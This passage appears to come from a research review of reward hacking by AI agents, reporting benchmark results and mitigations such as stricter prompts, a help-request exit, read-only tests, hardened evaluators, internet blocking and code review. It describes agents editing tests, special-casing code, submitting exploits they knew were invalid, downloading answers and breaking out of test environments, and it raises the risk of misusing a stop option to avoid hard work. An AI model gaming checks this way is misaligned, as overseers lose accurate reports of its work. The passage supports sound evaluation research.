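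*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and reviewers judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods made much less difference here, lowering the rate by 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid.

Instructions can also cause some of the cheating they are supposed to prevent. In one version of their impossible contest problems, Zhong and colleagues told models to follow the description and pass all the tests. The tests contradicted the description, so the models had conflicting orders, as in the shutdown tests. GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases with a loose prompt but 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. For o3, the strictest prompt reduced the rate from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on the software repairs, where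 a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

Giving the model an approved way to stop worked better there. Zhong and colleagues let it end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Here the designer wants the model to stop early when the task is impossible, but a model could also use this option to avoid difficult work.

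### Stricter evaluators and code review

Designers can also remove the shortcut. Thaman kept answer files out of the agent's reach, protected the scoring code, checked individual steps and made the format rules stricter. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman's evaluator also gave no credit when an agent crashed it or made it time out, which removes the incentive behind many of the older cases.

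In Zhong and colleagues' software-repair tasks, hiding the tests entirely reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but lowered performance on the solvable versions. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored that performance. Read-only access stopped models that cheated by editing the tests, but not those that wrote special cases into their code.

Many existing benchmarks still contain loopholes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models searched 1,860 tasks for exploits without seeing the evaluators' code. They found at least one exploit in 22% of the tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0. Because the models were told to cheat, the 22% figure measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often models would exploit them. A single task could have several independent loopholes,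 so closing one was often not enough.

Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-bench Pro task by removing the official solution from the project's history, after which the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. The researchers therefore recommend running fresh attempts after each repair as well as replaying the old exploit.

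Another fix, blocking internet access, showed how much success on a robotics task had depended on a shortcut. Three models had completed the task by downloading a description of the robot they were supposed to reconstruct. Without internet access, each model had three more attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded, this time honestly. The test environment also has to be securely isolated, because models trying to pass tests have sometimes broken into computer systems outside it.

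Code review can catch shortcuts that pass the tests. Hu and colleagues had either the coding agent or a separate agent review each program before submission. Both kinds of review reduced the number of hacks that got through, but the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

That cost can outweigh the benefit when cheating is rare. If 40 of 1,000 programs are hacks, a reviewer that catches 60% of hacks but wrongly rejects 5% of honest programs would stop 24 hacks and reject 48 honest programs. If 400 were hacks, the same reviewer would stop 240 and reject only 30 honest programs.

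Review is still needed when a system generates several programs and chooses among them. Hu and colleagues found that hacks could get through this selection, and that an agent assigning work could come to favour the agents that cheated. If the selection relies on the same weak tests, a program that bypasses them looks as good as a correct one.
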